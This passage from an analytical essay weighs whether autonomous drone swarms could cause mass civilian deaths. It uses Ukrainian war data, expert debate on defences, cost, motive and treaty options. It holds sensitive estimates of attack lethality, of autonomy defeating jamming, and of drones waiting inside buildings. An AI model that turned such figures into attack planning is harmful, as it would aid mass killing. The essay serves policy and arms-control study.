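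The 6,000 deaths in a day in the last column would still be mass harm by any reasonable definition, and Ukraine produces 200,000 FPV drones in less than nine days. It does not use that many in a day because it has too few pilots and Russia does not put enough soldiers within reach.

### Civilians, surprise and autonomy

Soldiers at the front are difficult targets because they dig in, spread out, carry jammers and shotguns, and listen for drones. People in a city at peace do none of this, so the second and third shares could be much higher in an attack on civilians. The software could also be simpler. Choussat points out that a drone on a battlefield has to tell friend from enemy and see through camouflage, but an attacker who does not care who is killed can skip both tasks.

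Civilians are much less exposed than soldiers in a field because most of them are indoors. An American survey in the 1990s found that people spent about 87% of their time in buildings and 6% in vehicles. At those rates, around 70,000 people in a city of one million would be outdoors at an average moment. A commenter on Aguirre's essay adds that people would have warning. Drones flying at 20 km/h need half an hour to spread 10 km, and by then the news would have spread by phone and most people would be under cover. The commenter expects the attack to end within minutes, when the batteries run down. Choussat disagrees, and expects drones to get into buildings and to lie in wait instead of flying until they run out of power.

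Kherson, in southern Ukraine, is the nearest thing to a test of these forecasts. Russian pilots across the river have hunted its residents with small drones since 2024. A UN commission of inquiry found in May 2025 that such attacks had killed almost 150 civilians in and around the city in ten months, and called them crimes against humanity. Many residents have left, but others have stayed, put up nets and kept the city supplied. This has been a slow campaign with a limited number of pilots, so it is better evidence about how people adapt than about what a sudden attack by many thousands of drones would do.

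Surprise would mainly raise the share of drones that reach their targets, because nobody would have switched on the defences. Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases in 2025 gives a rough idea of how much surprise helps. Its 117 drones destroyed about a dozen aircraft, or about one for every ten drones. The defenders were unprepared and the aircraft were large and parked in the open, although destroying one could take several hits. Surprise would help less against a second city, which would have warning from the attack on the first.

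Autonomy changes two of the numbers. Without the need for pilots, an attacker can launch a month's production of drones in an afternoon. Without a radio link, fewer drones are stopped by jamming. Joshi estimated on ChinaTalk that software that guides the last stretch of the flight already makes an average Ukrainian pilot about four times as likely to hit. Four times the Ukrainian rate would be 12%, but in those attacks a person had already found the target, and finding people without human help is harder.

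The only two reported cases of killing by fully autonomous drones suggest a higher rate. Ten drones killed "a couple" of soldiers near Bakhmut, and a group of about six killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, which makes about five deaths for about 16 drones. This ratio is nearly useless as an average, because both attacks became known only when somebody died, and nobody reports the autonomous drones that crash in a field. The drone that struck in Zaporizhzhia was also not aiming at people.

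Suppose, as a guess, that in a surprise attack on civilians 80% of autonomous drones arrived, 40% of those found a person, and 70% of those killed the person they found. About 22% of the drones launched would then kill someone, roughly seven times the Ukrainian rate. At that rate, Aguirre's 200,000 drones would kill about 45,000 people, a little under half his forecast. Rates between 3% and 22% seem defensible for a first attack on an unprepared city, and 50% looks too high except against a crowd in the open.

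### Defences

In *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"* (2017), published soon after the film, Scharre said the film's plot needed four assumptions: governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, no effective defence would exist, governments could not keep the weapons from terrorists, and terrorists could carry out large coordinated attacks. He found them doubtful at best. According to Turchin's summary, Russell, Aguirre and two colleagues replied that states do have reasons to build large drone forces, that small drones are hard to defend against, and that terrorists could obtain and use many of them.

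The record since then partly supports each side on defence. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said in December that Ukraine was now shooting down 80% of Russia's fast jet-powered drones (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). He called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation" for the air defence forces. An 80% interception rate cuts the deaths in the formula by four fifths, but an attacker can offset that by sending five times as many drones.

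Small drones are harder to shoot down. Ukrainian forces hit 408,000 Russian drones in just under ten months of 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine's Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026). About 125,000 were multirotors, the type that includes most small attack drones. Russia said it made 1.5 million drones in 2024 and has expanded production since, so gunfire and interceptors probably stop fewer than one small drone in ten. Jamming, nets and technical failure must account for most of the other drones that do not arrive. Jamming has been the most useful of these, but it will become less effective as drones become autonomous.

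Kallenborn, citing Scharre, lists lasers, guns, microwaves, nets and friendly swarms among the possible defences. He uses an inventory from the Drone Center at Bard College, which had found 537 systems on the market for countering flying drones. He also cites a simulation in which eight drones overwhelmed an American destroyer's defences and scored about four hits, though jamming reduced the number. If half of a small group can get through to a warship, the number of countermeasures available is a poor guide to how safe a city would be.

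The disagreement is over whether the victims have prepared. Nets and guns can protect a road, a barracks or a parliament. Choussat argues that they cannot cover a whole city, because buildings block the line of fire and people have to keep moving around, and that an attacker can study the defences in advance. Kallenborn agrees that crowds of civilians would have little or no protection. But partial defences can still save many lives. If sirens and shelters cut the share of robots that find a person from 40% to 10%, three quarters of the people who would have died survive. Israel and Ukraine have both kept civilian deaths from missiles and drones low in this way, though doing so has disrupted daily life for years.

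### Cost and supply

In a 2022 review, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke concluded that swarms were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe soon, citing cost, production and motive. They defined a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world, over a period of minutes to several years.

Maas and colleagues compare Aguirre's figure of $400 per death with a 1969 UN study, which estimated that each civilian casualty cost an attacker about $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, and less with chemical or biological weapons. They judge that swarms would be somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction.

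The UN study's figures are in 1969 prices. In 2020 dollars, they are about $14,000 for conventional weapons and $5,600 for nuclear weapons, so Aguirre's drones would be far cheaper than either. If it took 23 drones to cause one casualty, as in Ukraine, and each drone cost $200 including transport, a casualty would cost $4,600, close to the nuclear figure. If each drone cost $500 and transport again doubled the price, a casualty would cost $23,000, more than with conventional weapons. Cost therefore rules out swarms only if drones stay expensive and most of them fail.

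The objection about production is weaker now than when it was made. Maas and colleagues cited a 2019 forecast that the world would buy 2,000 attack drones over the following decade, and sales of about 5 million consumer drones in 2020. Ukraine alone now makes more than 5 million FPVs a year. At the Ukrainian rate of 33 drones per death, killing a million people would take 33 million drones. That is nearly four years of Ukraine's present output, or less than two years at Zelensky's target of 20 million a year. A large state could build that many, but getting them to several regions of the world, within range of people who had not taken cover, would be much harder.

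Production is still a serious obstacle for an armed group. The commenter on Aguirre's essay doubts that anyone but a state could order hundreds of thousands of autonomous killing machines, and Maas and colleagues add that preparations on that scale would be hard to hide. Choussat replies that a friendly government might supply the machines. That is plausible for hundreds or thousands of drones, but a government that supplied 200,000 would have to expect the victims to trace them back to it.

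### Motive

Most armies have little use for a weapon that kills civilians indiscriminately. Maas and colleagues note that the states best able to build huge swarms already have more destructive weapons. Choussat largely agrees about the United States and China. He worries more about weaker states that have no nuclear weapons and want a way to frighten a stronger enemy. He argues that a swarm suits them because its effects, unlike those of a disease, stay within one city.

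Kallenborn doubts that a drone swarm would frighten an enemy enough to deter it. A deterrent has to be reliable, and the target of a swarm can improve its defences. Nuclear weapons are more reliable partly because a single missile can destroy a city centre. If ten missiles each have a 20% chance of getting through, there is an 89% chance that at least one does. If 20% of a swarm gets through, it does only 20% of the damage the full swarm would have done. The drones also share their software, so a single flaw could stop nearly all of them at once, and their owner might not learn of it until the day of the attack.

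Governments have also carried out mass killings of civilians without robots. In Rwanda in 1994, militias and their helpers murdered between 500,000 and 800,000 people in about 100 days, mostly with machetes, clubs and guns. That is 5,000 to 8,000 deaths a day, several times the number drones kill on the worst days in Ukraine. But the killing required many participants, around 200,000 by one estimate. Autonomous weapons could let a government do without most of these people, including those who might refuse. Kallenborn thinks regimes bent on genocide might want such weapons for this reason. Maas and colleagues, who are sceptical about most of the other scenarios, list genocide and internal repression among the cases that need more study.

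### Whether swarms are weapons of mass destruction

This is also the best argument for calling swarms weapons of mass destruction. Aguirre defines such a weapon as one that lets a single person cause many deaths without an army or similar organisation behind them. Rifles have killed more people than nuclear weapons have, but each rifle needs someone to fire it. Under this definition, an autonomous drone fleet qualifies, but a remotely controlled fleet of the same size with one pilot per drone does not.

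Kallenborn judges whether swarms are weapons of mass destruction by three features that set nuclear, chemical and biological weapons apart: how much harm they do, how they kill, and whether they can spare civilians. Large enough swarms can do enough harm, although he accepts that they are less lethal than the traditional weapons. They don't meet the second criterion, because they kill by ordinary means. Whether they meet the third depends on who chooses the targets. He thinks only armed swarms that choose their own targets belong in the category, because software cannot yet reliably tell a soldier from a farmer with a rifle, or recognise that a soldier is wounded.

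The result of that second test could change with the technology. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Kallenborn cites, argues that robots might one day distinguish civilians better than soldiers do, since robots don't need to fire to protect themselves. Aguirre warns that a weapon that can spare children can also pick out an ethnic group, and that an attacker may find it easier to justify killing people it has selected.

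Whether the label fits also depends on the swarm's size. Kallenborn has argued that swarms could match the destruction of Hiroshima, where at least 140,000 people died, but not that of a large hydrogen bomb. At Ukraine's rate, killing 140,000 people would take 4.6 million drones, more than six months of Ukrainian FPV production. At the guessed rate of 22%, it would take about 625,000. A swarm of 50 would be an ordinary weapon, but its design would not distinguish it from part of the larger force.

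If states accepted Kallenborn's classification of autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction, the treaties on outer space and the seabed would cover them, because both ban the placing of such weapons there without defining the term. Kallenborn also wants the United States to extend its export controls and non-proliferation programmes to these swarms. Russell proposes measures to stop anyone from acquiring drones in large numbers. Manufacturers would check who their customers are, and governments would watch for anyone stockpiling components or building assembly lines. An order for 200,000 drones would be difficult to miss, although a few dozen would escape these checks.
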